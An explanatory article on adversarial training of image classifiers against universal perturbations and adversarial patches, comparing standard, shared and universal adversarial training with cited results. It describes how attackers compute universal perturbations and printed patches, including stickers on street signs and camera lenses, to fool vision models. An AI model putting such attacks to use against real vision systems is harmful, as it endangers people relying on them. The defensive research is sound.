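# Adversarial training against universal perturbations and adversarial patches

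## What are universal perturbations and adversarial patches, and what would it mean to resist them?

In adversarial training, developers attack an image-recognition model while training it and fit it to the attacked images to harden it against such attacks. The best-known form defends against attackers who alter one known picture at a time. Other attacks use a single pattern, computed in advance, that causes errors on many pictures the attacker has never seen. The pattern can be a faint change to every pixel (a universal perturbation) or a visible block of pixels that covers part of the image (a universal patch).

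The target is usually an image classifier, a function that takes an image x and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its output also depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to y, which is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, while an attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

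Most of the research assumes that the attacker has extensive knowledge of the model and access to it. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018), the attacker knows the architecture and weights, can run any input through the model, and can compute gradients, which show for each pixel whether a brighter or darker value would raise the loss. A universal attacker doesn't have the images to which the pattern will be applied, only other images of the same general kind.

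### One pattern, many images

A universal perturbation ξ is an array of small numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, that the attacker adds to every image:

F(x, ξ) = clip(x + ξ), with every entry of ξ between −ε and +ε

The clip sets any value outside the valid range, usually 0 to 255, to the nearest limit. The budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They required the perturbation to have a small norm and to change the prediction on at least a chosen share of natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. When the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that moves that image across the classifier's decision boundary, then shrinks the total perturbation to fit the budget.

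With ε = 10 and 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this produced perturbations that were almost invisible and changed the predicted label on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 fresh images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A set of only 500 images was enough to fool one network, GoogLeNet, on more than 30% of fresh images. The perturbations also carried over between networks: one computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the labels on each of the other five. (These are rates of changed labels, which is not quite the same as errors, since a network may have had some of the images wrong to begin with.)

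The patch came a year later. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on being inconspicuous and replaced part of the image outright. With a mask m that equals 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

F(x, ξ, r) = (1 − m) · x + m · ξ

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel and r stands for the random draw that decides where the mask, and the patch with it, goes. There is no ε here. Inside its area the patch may take any colour at all, and outside it the image stays as it was, so the limit on the attacker is one of size.

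Brown and colleagues optimised their patch to maximise the average log-probability of a chosen wrong class across images, locations, rotations and scales. In their demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch on the table as a printed sticker, the network's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. They believe, but do not claim to have shown, that the attack works because a classifier that gives one label per image must learn to pick out the most salient item, and a patch can be far more salient than any real object.

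Universal attacks have to change an image more than image-specific attacks, which are computed for a single known image. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that universal perturbations on ImageNet typically use ε = 10, while ε = 2 is often enough for an image-specific attack. Brown and colleagues likewise needed a much larger area for their patches than image-specific attacks do, and they cite an image-specific attack that succeeds on most 32 × 32 images by changing a single pixel.

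Universal attacks are convenient for the attacker and can be carried out in the physical world. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed faint dots on a transparent sheet and stuck it over a camera lens, so that the same blurry spots appeared in every frame. Across five pairs of a true class and a chosen wrong class, the stickers made the classifier predict the chosen class 52% of the time on average and cut its accuracy to 27%. Each sticker had to work on only one class of object, seen from many angles and distances, so it was universal in a narrower sense than the perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

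An attacker needs only a printer to make a patch. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) puts plain stickers at the same spot on every street sign. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes patches printed on coated paper, placed on car roofs or on the ground around the cars, and photographed from 40 to 60 metres up. Such a patch must still work after it is printed and photographed, and when viewpoint, distance and light change. To achieve this, according to *AdvScene* (2026), the patch is commonly optimised over random rotations, scalings and changes of brightness, much as Brown and colleagues did.

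Demonstrations make these attacks' success outside the laboratory look more certain than it is. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests for often being unsystematic and presenting isolated successes. Research on defences mostly avoids the problem by testing digitally. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) point out in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* that an attacker who can set pixel values exactly is strictly stronger than one with a printer. A model that withstands the digital attack should therefore withstand its printed version too.

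### Three risks and their order

Resistance needs a measure. Mummadi and colleagues work with three, each of them an average loss over the whole distribution of images. Write E for that average and S for the set of perturbations the attacker may use:

expected risk = E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

universal risk = max over ξ in S of E[ L(θ, x + ξ, y) ]

adversarial risk = E[ max over ξ in S of L(θ, x + ξ, y) ]

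Expected risk involves no attacker. Universal risk and adversarial risk differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Under universal risk, the attacker must choose one ξ before seeing the images, whereas under adversarial risk the attacker sees each image first and chooses a ξ to suit it.

If S contains the zero perturbation, which changes nothing, then

expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ adversarial risk

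The left half holds because a universal attacker can always choose the zero perturbation, which yields the expected risk, and the maximum over S is at least the value at any member of S. For the right half, let ξ* be the worst single perturbation. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image can still choose ξ* every time, and so does at least as well as the universal attacker. Switching to a more damaging perturbation on any image only raises the average.

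A toy case shows how far apart the three can lie. Take two equally likely images, both of which the classifier gets right, and let the attacker choose between doing nothing, perturbation A and perturbation B. A fools the classifier on image 1 only and B on image 2 only. Count 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer:

| | No change | A | B | Worst choice for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
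| Image 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The expected risk is 0. The universal risk is 0.5, because A and B each fool only one of the two images. The adversarial risk is 1, because the attacker can use A on image 1 and B on image 2. A defender who cared only about universal attacks but measured adversarial risk would conclude that the classifier always fails, when a universal attack fools it on only half the images.

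A model's universal risk can be no higher than its adversarial risk at the same budget ε, so training against image-specific attacks also protects against universal ones. Shafahi and colleagues accept this but note that universal attackers tend to use a larger ε. They write that on a dataset as large as ImageNet, nobody could train a model to resist image-specific attacks at the budgets common for universal perturbations.

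A patch always covers part of the image, so S contains no "zero patch" and the proof of the left half of the inequality no longer applies. The right half still holds, because an attacker who can tailor the patch to each image can also use the same patch on every image.

### Searching for the worst case

For a neural network nobody can compute these maxima exactly. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts from some perturbation within the budget, often random noise, and repeats one update:

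ξ ← Π[ ξ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + ξ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss rises. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by exactly the step size α. The projection Π then returns the result to the allowed set. For a budget ε, it clips any entry beyond ±ε back to that limit. For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, an entry at +7 with a positive gradient moves to +9 and returns to +8. For a patch, only the pixels under the mask move, and the projection just keeps them valid colours. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered image.

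To attack many images with one perturbation ξ, the attacker averages the loss over a set of images before taking the gradient. Stochastic PGD (S-PGD) draws a new set at each step.

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, and a higher one may exist elsewhere. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different maxima, but the losses there were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. However, their evidence concerns perturbations made for one image at a time, and the same may not hold for a patch optimised over thousands of images.

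Most papers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Because an attack such as PGD may miss the worst case, robust accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy under the best possible attack. If the loss counts errors, as in the toy case, clean accuracy is one minus the expected risk, and robust accuracy is at least one minus the universal or the adversarial risk.

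Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it against image-specific attacks at ε = 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When Shafahi and colleagues tried a universal perturbation with the same budget on a network trained in the same way, accuracy was 86.1%, only slightly below its clean accuracy of 87.25%. The gap between universal and adversarial risk therefore appears in trained networks as well as in two-image examples.

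Robustness to image-specific attacks has improved since then, but it still lowers clean accuracy. This robustness is now usually measured with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test. The hardened CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have 27% to 64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8, and 82% to 94% clean accuracy.

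### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single problem with two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over ξ in S of L(θ, x + ξ, y) ]

The expression after "min over θ of" is the adversarial risk. In the inner layer, an attack such as PGD looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most on each training image. In the outer layer, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The worst perturbation changes with the weights, but Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the current worst perturbation still gives a valid descent direction for the maximum loss. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

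For a defender whose concern is universal attacks, the natural problem has the maximum and the average the other way round:

min over θ of max over ξ in S of E[ L(θ, x + ξ, y) ]

This change makes training require far more computation. In the original problem each image has its own maximum, so attacking a batch of 128 images requires only those images. In the universal problem there is a single maximum, of an average over the entire data distribution. With a training set of 50,000 images, one exact gradient step on ξ requires a pass through all of them, about 390 times the work of a step on the batch. A small sample would take less computation, but a perturbation fitted to a handful of images tends not to work on others, in which case it isn't universal.

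The defender would also have to repeat the whole search thousands of times in a single training run, because the worst ξ depends on the weights, and the weights change after every batch.

Computing the perturbations once and reusing them does not solve this problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F, added one of them to about half of the training images, and trained for five more passes through the data. A new perturbation computed against the retrained network still changed 76.2% of its predictions, down from 93.7%, because the network had adapted to perturbations computed for its old weights. Even occasional recomputation is slow. Mummadi and colleagues timed the defence on CIFAR-10 at 3,118 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 189 for standard adversarial training.

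Practical methods therefore replace the universal maximum with something easier to compute. Standard adversarial training (AT) attacks each image separately and relies on the inequality between the risks. Shared adversarial training (SAT) computes one perturbation for each group of images in a batch, which gives a risk between the universal and the adversarial. Universal adversarial training (UAT) keeps a single perturbation and updates it alongside the weights, on the assumption that neither changes much in one step. Meta adversarial training (MAT) maintains a pool of learned starting points, from which a few attack steps are meant to reach a strong universal pattern.

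## How does standard adversarial training build its attacks?

Standard adversarial training (AT) runs a fresh PGD attack on every image in every batch. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues carried out each training step as follows:

1. For each image, draw a random perturbation with every entry between −8 and +8.
2. Take K = 7 PGD steps of size 2, clipping every entry to ±8 after each one.
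3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and update the weights once.
4. Discard the perturbations.

Take a single colour value of 120 whose random start happens to be +5. Three steps might go like this:

| Step | Entry before | Sign of gradient | Entry after moving by 2 | Entry after projection | Colour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | + | +7 | +7 | 127 |
| 2 | +7 | + | +9 | +8 | 128 |
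| 3 | +8 | − | +6 | +6 | 126 |

The projection changes the entry only in step 2, where the entry overshoots the budget. The sign flips in step 3, which can happen because the network's response to this pixel depends on all the others, and they have changed too. Seven steps of 2 can move an entry 14 units within an allowed range of 16, so the random start only slightly restricts where it ends up.

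Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per image in each batch. Training makes many passes through the data, and each image gets a new start on each pass, so they saw no benefit in restarting the attack within a batch.

Most of the computation goes into the attack. A forward pass runs the images through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass works back through the layers to get the gradients. Each attack step needs one of each, as does the weight update, so a K-step attack requires K + 1 forward and backward passes per update. For K = 5 that is six, compared with one in ordinary training. Measured times are roughly in line with this. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reported 5,418 minutes for seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 780 for ordinary training. Metzen and colleagues, with K = 5 on Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 photographs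 in 200 classes), needed just under two days on one GPU, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training.

### Cheaper attacks, and how they fail

The obvious way to reduce computation is to cut K to one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet models on single-step attacks, and the models became robust to single-step attacks. Some did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to build the perturbation, and a model can learn to exploit regularities in that perturbation, an effect they called label leaking. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM with a large ε, they saw the same effect, and the networks had no robustness to PGD.

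Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that single-step training can work if the attack starts from random noise. They trained the following models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with the same network and a shortened training schedule, then attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
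|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8, from random noise | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10, from random noise | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16, from random noise | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training, 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The two models with 0.00% had undergone what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero during training. This failure does not show up in clean accuracy. They attribute it to the training attack covering too little of the allowed set. From a zero start, a step of 8 moves every entry with a non-zero gradient to exactly +8 or −8. A step of 16 does the same from any start, since even an entry at −8 can reach +8. With a random start and a step of 10, about three in eight entries stop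 short of the limit, so the network also trains on values in between.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked a collapsed model with FGSM perturbations of various sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at some sizes, such as 6, but dropped sharply at others, such as 2, so a smaller perturbation could do more damage than a larger one. Training had lowered the model's loss at the points the training attack reached and left it high elsewhere.

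To catch the collapse early, Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient at the attack's random start with the gradient after the step. Training already computes both, except that the second must be extended by one layer, so the check adds almost no computation. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their training method draws a separate random step size for each pixel value and lowers the maximum step size when the gradients diverge. Other groups have added more noise or penalised networks whose loss is sharply curved near the training images. Such remedies were still appearing in 2026, which suggests that single-step training remains fragile across datasets and networks.

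"Free" training, from Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, saves computation by using a single backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the image, then updating both at once. This would give each image only one attack step, so the method repeats each batch m times in a row. It also divides the number of passes through the data by m, which keeps the total work close to that of ordinary training. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes and the model reached 46.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step model. Clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.0% compared with 87.3%.

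The free method also carries its perturbations over to the next batch, where they become the starting points for different images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why a perturbation made for one batch should suit another, and suspected that any non-zero start would work. When they tested this in single-step training, starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4% accuracy under PGD, and starting from random noise gave 44.0%.

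Much of free training's speed advantage disappeared once researchers adopted faster schedules for all the methods. In the same paper, free training and seven-step PGD each took about 17 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, while single-step training took about six minutes. Free training is still used, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

### Why image-by-image training should stop universal attacks

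Standard adversarial training never builds a universal perturbation. It protects against universal perturbations only by lowering the adversarial risk, which is an upper bound on the universal risk at the same perturbation budget.

This argument holds only if the inner loop comes close to the maximum. The loss that PGD reaches is a lower bound on the adversarial risk, so it may be lower than the universal risk. Suppose the training attack reaches an average loss of 0.4 when the true maximum averages 2.0. A universal perturbation could then reach an average loss of 1.5 without violating the inequality, and the training loss would not reveal it. Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case, in which the model appears robust to the training attack but a better attack succeeds on every image.

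There is fairly good evidence that PGD with several steps finds nearly the strongest attack when perturbations are small. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many starts end at similar losses and that the loss levels off after a small number of steps. Wong and colleagues tested PGD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using networks small enough for an exact solver to establish whether any perturbation within the budget could succeed. At ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a PGD-trained network classified 97.7% of images correctly under PGD, and the solver confirmed that no allowed perturbation could change the result for 96.7%, so PGD missed successful attacks on at most about 1% of the images. The solver could not finish at ε = 0.3, the budget used in training, or handle networks for larger datasets.

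The argument also requires training to succeed at the chosen budget, and it sometimes fails. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training gave accurate classifiers. Larger networks avoided this. Even when training works, robust accuracy falls as the budget grows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with PGD had 48.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8 and 17.0% at ε = 16. The paper's proposed method raised accuracy at ε = 16 to only 22.1%.

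A model with a low guarantee may still be robust to universal attacks, as the wide gap between accuracy under universal and image-specific attacks on CIFAR-10 shows.

### Can it reach the budgets of universal attacks on ImageNet?

In 2018, when few groups had the computing resources to try, Shafahi and colleagues claimed that nobody could train an ImageNet model to resist image-specific attacks at ε = 10. The claim concerned untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class and are therefore harder to resist than targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen class. *Adversarial Training for Free!* cites two ImageNet efforts, which used 53 and 128 GPUs and both trained against targeted attacks.

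Training methods that needed less compute soon made the experiment possible on one machine, though with smaller perturbations. Using free training on ImageNet, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues got a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, to 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2. At ε = 4, accuracy under PGD was 31.8% and clean accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.0% clean accuracy for a normally trained network. They went up to ε = 7 and reported that robust models become difficult to train as ε grows. A network three times as deep gained about four points at ε = 4. Wong and colleagues reached 30.2% at ε = 4 in 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for free training.

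More recent work has improved on these results without a comparable increase in the perturbation budget. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training and comparing robust ImageNet models, includes both convolutional networks and transformers. Its ResNet-50 beats free training by 6.3 points and single-step training by 8.7 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is also higher. The benchmark uses ε = 4, so it cannot settle the 2018 claim about ε = 10, though that claim may be out of date because networks and computing budgets have grown enormously. For now, the upper-bound argument has its best support on ImageNet at less than half the perturbation budget that universal attacks usually use. A model trained at ε = 4 may well resist some universal perturbations at ε = 10, but the inequality does not guarantee it.

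### From perturbations to patches

Adapting the loop to patches takes few changes. For each image, the algorithm draws a location at random and fills the patch area with random colours. The attack steps then change only the pixels under the mask, within the full range of 0 to 1 in the experiments of Metzen and colleagues. With a step size of 0.1, for instance, a value of 0.95 might rise to 1.05 and return to 1. The location stays fixed through all K steps and the weight update that follows. (Training can also seek out the most damaging location, at extra cost.)

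The inequality still holds when the patch location is random, because the attack on each image is computed for a known location. Metzen and colleagues therefore expect such a patch to cause a higher loss on its own image than a universal patch would.

The inner loop is much less likely to get close to the maximum for patches. At ε = 8, a perturbation entry has a range of 16 units out of 255, and seven steps of 2 cover 14 of them. A patch value can take the full pixel range, from 0 to 1. In their AT baseline, Metzen and colleagues took five steps and drew the step size for each image at random between 0.0001 and 0.1, on a logarithmic scale. Half of these draws fall below about 0.003, and five steps of that size move a value by less than 2% of its range. Even five steps of the largest size cover only half of it. Many of the training patches must therefore have stayed close to the random noise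 they started from.

Metzen and colleagues write that PGD from a random start would need a very large K to match the patches their method produces. They also say they did not tune the baselines' step sizes extensively. Such a weak inner loop could explain much of why the AT model kept only 6% accuracy under the strongest universal patch in their tests, so the result is poor evidence against computing a separate patch for each image.

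## How does training on a perturbation shared by several images work?

Shared adversarial training (SAT) computes one new perturbation for each group of training images in every batch. Earlier defences used full universal perturbations, which took so long to compute that the defences made them rarely and stored them for reuse.

### Training on stored perturbations

The simplest store of shared perturbations is the pool of ten that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-F. To guard against overfitting, they scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest multiple that changed the label, which worked better than adding it at full strength. After training on this pool, they computed ten more perturbations for the retrained network and trained again. A new perturbation then changed the network's label on 80.0% of images, up from 76.2% after the first round.

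Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, replaced the pool with a generator, a second network that can produce many different perturbations, each from 100 random numbers. They trained a generator against a CIFAR-10 classifier, retrained the classifier on the generator's output, and repeated this with a new generator each time for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the classifier correctly labeled nearly all images carrying the current generator's perturbations, but the next generator could still fool it. Attack success fell by only 25% between the first round and the last, and then neither the generators nor the classifier improved.

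In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) kept every perturbation they made. Their method adapts fictitious play, a game theory procedure in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. The classifier trains for 5,000 or 10,000 steps, depending on the dataset, on clean images and images with the perturbations collected so far. The algorithm then computes a new universal perturbation against the classifier and adds it to the collection.

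On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, this classifier withstood newly computed perturbations better than one trained with AT, which had no robustness. That surprised Pérolat and colleagues, who attributed it to the large budget. In later CIFAR-10 experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, with training budgets from 2 to 26, AT instead offered a better trade-off between clean accuracy and universal robustness than either the pool or the growing collection. They did not reproduce the setup of Pérolat and colleagues exactly, so differences in implementation may partly explain the disagreement.

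Stored perturbations probably protect so poorly because the network overfits to them. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, so ten perturbations are ten points in a 3,072-dimensional space. Training lowers the loss at those points, which a network can achieve by learning to discount those ten patterns. An attacker can still use many others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet and found that no pair scored above 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

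A growing collection has the same problem if it grows slowly. The training loss of Pérolat and colleagues averages over the collections from all earlier rounds, so it counts older items many times. By the tenth round, their formula gives clean images 36% of the weight and the newest perturbation less than 1%.

Training on precomputed pools of perturbations did little better in a more recent test. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, fine-tuned models on ten perturbations aimed at the same wrong class as the test attack, an advantage a real defender would not have. Average accuracy under attack rose from about 12% to 47.6%, with no loss of clean accuracy, but the models still predicted the attack's target class on 22.3% of images.

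Their own method stores no perturbations. They noticed that universal perturbations concentrate the activity in a network's deep layers on a few units, so they fine-tune on images altered to cause the same concentration. This raised average accuracy under attack across seven networks to 69.3% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. However, their main comparison appears to use perturbations computed for the original networks, which is an easier test than using new ones computed for the fine-tuned networks.

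### One perturbation for each heap

Mummadi and colleagues compute new perturbations in every batch, and keep this affordable by asking less of each one. A perturbation has to work only on a small group of training images, which they call a heap. They split a batch of d images into d/s heaps of s images each, and call s the sharedness. With d = 128 and s = 64, there are two heaps and therefore two perturbations. A training step on CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

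1. Split the 128 images into two heaps of 64 and draw one random perturbation within the budget for each heap.
2. Add each perturbation to all 64 images in its heap, and compute the gradient of the loss for every image.
3. Average the gradients within each heap. Move every entry of the heap's perturbation by ε/2 in the direction given by the sign of the average, then clip it to ±ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each perturbation has had four updates.
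5. Add the finished perturbations to the images, update the weights and discard the perturbations.

Four updates of ε/2 are enough to move an entry of the perturbation across the whole allowed range, from −ε to +ε. With s = 1, the procedure is the same as AT and produces 128 separate perturbations. With s = 8, every eight images share a perturbation, so it produces 16.

Because SAT averages the gradients over a heap, the shared perturbation may not raise the loss on every image. Suppose a heap has four images, and the gradients for one pixel value are +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.5. AT would raise the value on the first three images and lower it on the fourth. SAT lowers it on all four because the average is −0.05, although this reduces the loss on the first three.

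Mummadi and colleagues suggest that training on such compromises might help because a perturbation shared by 64 images is limited in much the same way as a universal one. A perturbation made for one image can add patterns typical of another class or erase existing features, for instance by weakening the edges of a window. A universal perturbation cannot erase the edges in images it was not made for, so it has to rely on adding patterns. SAT therefore concentrates on added patterns, and the resulting models are less robust to image-specific attacks, which can also erase features.

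### Why sharing tightens the bound

AT minimises the adversarial risk, which may lie far above the universal risk. Sharing closes part of that gap. Write ρ(s) for the risk when the attacker must use one perturbation for every s images:

ρ(s) = E[ max over ξ in S of (1/s) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ + ξ, yᵢ) ]

The sum runs over the s images in a heap, and E averages over heaps. If s doubles each time, then

adversarial risk = ρ(1) ≥ ρ(2) ≥ ρ(4) ≥ … ≥ ρ(d) ≥ universal risk

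Each inequality up to ρ(d) means that merging two heaps of equal size cannot raise the risk. Suppose the worst perturbation for one heap gives an average loss of 2.0 and the worst for another gives 1.6, so the average over both is 1.8. After the merger, the same perturbation is applied to both heaps. It can cause an average loss of at most 2.0 on the first and 1.6 on the second, so the merged heap's loss cannot exceed 1.8, and it equals 1.8 only if one perturbation is the worst for both.

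The last inequality holds because an attacker who may choose a new perturbation for every batch can still use the worst universal one each time.

The toy case from the first section gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let its two images stand for two equally common kinds of image, with perturbation A fooling only the first kind and B only the second. In a random heap of two, both images are of the same kind half the time, and the attacker fools both. Otherwise the attacker fools one of the two. The risk is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The same reasoning for larger heaps gives:

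| Images sharing a perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images fooled | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Most of the gap closes while s, the number of images sharing a perturbation, is still small. In preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues likewise saw a strong gain from raising a small s and diminishing returns beyond s = 64.

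As with AT, the bound depends on how close the attack comes to the worst case, which Mummadi and colleagues acknowledge. A few PGD steps may come close for one image but fall well short for 64. In that case, the training loss falls as s rises partly because the search gets worse. The chain also doesn't imply that a shared perturbation is a strong universal one. It is optimized for the images in its heap, and the smaller the heap, the less likely it is to work on other images.

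*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) derives another chain of bounds, in which the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each image, but only from those that fool the model on at least k images in the data. Raising k leaves fewer perturbations to choose from, which tightens the bound. The bound remains valid as long as the worst universal perturbation fools the model on at least k images.

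Their training method approximates the case k = 2 by adding to each image the perturbations computed for the other images in its batch. It then calculates how far the network's outputs could move within a small region around each perturbed image. The aim is to train models whose robustness a solver can prove, whereas SAT comes with no such proof. In one comparison, the proven accuracy under universal perturbations was 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for earlier universal adversarial training methods.

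### Capping the attacker's loss

Averaging the loss over a heap creates a difficulty that AT does not have. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one image that the model gets wrong with great confidence can outweigh several modest errors. Take a heap of four images and two candidate perturbations, P and Q. The made-up figures below are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct class, with the losses in brackets:

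| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.0001 (9.21) | 0.15 (1.90) |
| Image 2 | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.15 (1.90) |
| Image 3 | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.15 (1.90) |
| Image 4 | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.70 (0.36) |
| Average loss | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Average loss, capped at 1.61 | 0.48 | 1.30 |

If some wrong class has a probability above 0.15 wherever the correct class has 0.15, P fools the model on one image and Q on three. An attack that maximises the plain average loss still selects P, because one image's loss of 9.21 raises P's average above Q's.

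Mummadi and colleagues therefore replace the attacker's loss L with min(L, −log 0.2). The cap is about 1.61, the loss at which the correct class has a probability of 0.2. Once an image passes that point, pushing it further gains the attacker nothing. Its gradient becomes zero, and the other images in the heap decide where the perturbation moves next. With the cap, Q scores higher than P. (Shafahi and colleagues independently put a similar cap into universal adversarial training.)

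The cap only approximates a count of errors. An image may already be misclassified when its correct class has a probability of 0.4, if another class has 0.5, yet the attack will keep pushing the correct class down to 0.2. With ten classes, the correct one can also still rank first at 0.19. Because of the cap, the attack no longer maximizes cross-entropy. The chain of bounds still holds for the capped loss, since the argument about merging works for any loss, but it does not carry over to the uncapped cross-entropy.

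### Mixing clean and attacked images

To limit the drop in clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training, Mummadi and colleagues minimise a weighted sum:

σ · (loss on attacked images) + (1 − σ) · (loss on clean images)

The weight σ applies to both AT and SAT. With σ = 0, the model trains as usual, and with σ = 1, it learns only from attacked images. The CIFAR-10 experiments used values of σ from 0.3 to 0.9. For s = 64 and ε = 10, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced clean accuracy from 91.90% to 90.85%.

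With any σ below 1, the training objective is no longer guaranteed to lie above the universal risk. For example, if the clean loss is 0.2, the attacked loss 1.0 and the universal risk 0.6, then σ = 0.3 gives an objective of 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is below the universal risk. Mixing the two losses may still be worthwhile, because the aim is to balance accuracy on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, SAT with s = 64 nearly tripled the perturbation size needed to cause 75% errors and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3.5 percentage points.

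### What it costs, and where it is weak

Mummadi and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data for each defence:

| Defence | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|
| AT | 189 |
| SAT | 189 |
| Precomputed pool | 3,118 |
| Growing collection | 3,840 |

SAT takes no longer than AT because both send the same 128 images through the network the same number of times, and averaging the gradients adds almost no time.

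How long the stored-set defences took depends heavily on how Mummadi and colleagues ran them. They generated the perturbations with the slow image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. For the pool, they computed ten perturbations on 10,000 images for every five passes. For the growing collection, they computed one perturbation on the entire training set at the start of every pass.

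Pérolat and colleagues had used ordinary gradient steps and made new perturbations far less often than SAT, which makes two for every batch of 128 images. On CIFAR-10, they took 20,000 attack steps on batches of 100 images for every 10,000 weight updates on batches of 256. The attack processed about 0.8 images for each image used in training, which should less than double the total computation. But the classifier trained for the equivalent of 51 passes through the data between new perturbations.

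One pass through CIFAR-10 takes 391 batches, so SAT performs 1,564 rounds of attack steps, but no single perturbation receives more than four. Mummadi and colleagues tested the finished models with 200 steps of S-PGD, so the test perturbations may be much better optimised than any used in training.

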